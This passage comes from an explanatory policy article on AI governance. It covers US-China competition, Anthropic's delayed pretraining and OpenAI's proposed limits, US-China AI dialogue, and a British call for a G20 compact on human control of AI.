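ChinaTalk's estimates weaken the claims that China would overtake the United States and that the United States therefore can't act without a treaty. They are less helpful to people who want only restricted tools, because general agents would still reach the market even if the United States acted first and kept its lead. A Chinese developer that stays seven months behind will still release agents as capable as today's best American ones by the middle of 2027, quite possibly with open weights.

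Competition between domestic companies matters too. AI executives have suggested that companies would need government consent to slow down together without breaking antitrust law, but in September President Trump dismissed warnings of disaster as exaggerated. On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company was delaying the pretraining of its next flagship model by at least six weeks. He wrote that only a law could make every company comply. A few hours later OpenAI proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than people a superintelligence could become, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Neither company proposed to stop selling agents.

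### International agreement so far

In September, the United States and China announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. When the two presidents met in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details. China said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that people must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, Voice of America reported, but no written statement from the talks included that agreement.

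On 30 November British Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for a broader international agreement that people must always remain in control of AI, in a statement from his office titled *We need to draw a line in the sand*. He plans to use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. He has indicated that international principles should come before a British AI law.

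Governments can agree on human control partly because the phrase can be read in many ways. A country could sign such a compact and still let companies sell general agents, as long as each agent had a stop button and a person responsible for using it. Nobody has yet proposed to the G20 that countries keep AI's autonomy, generality or intelligence low. Countries that agreed to do so would each want proof that the others were complying, and judging by Kaplan's figures, counting chips would provide less proof than negotiators had hoped. Amodei has suggested starting with agreements that serve every country's interests, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. Such a ban would address misuse and might build some trust, but it wouldn't restrict agents.
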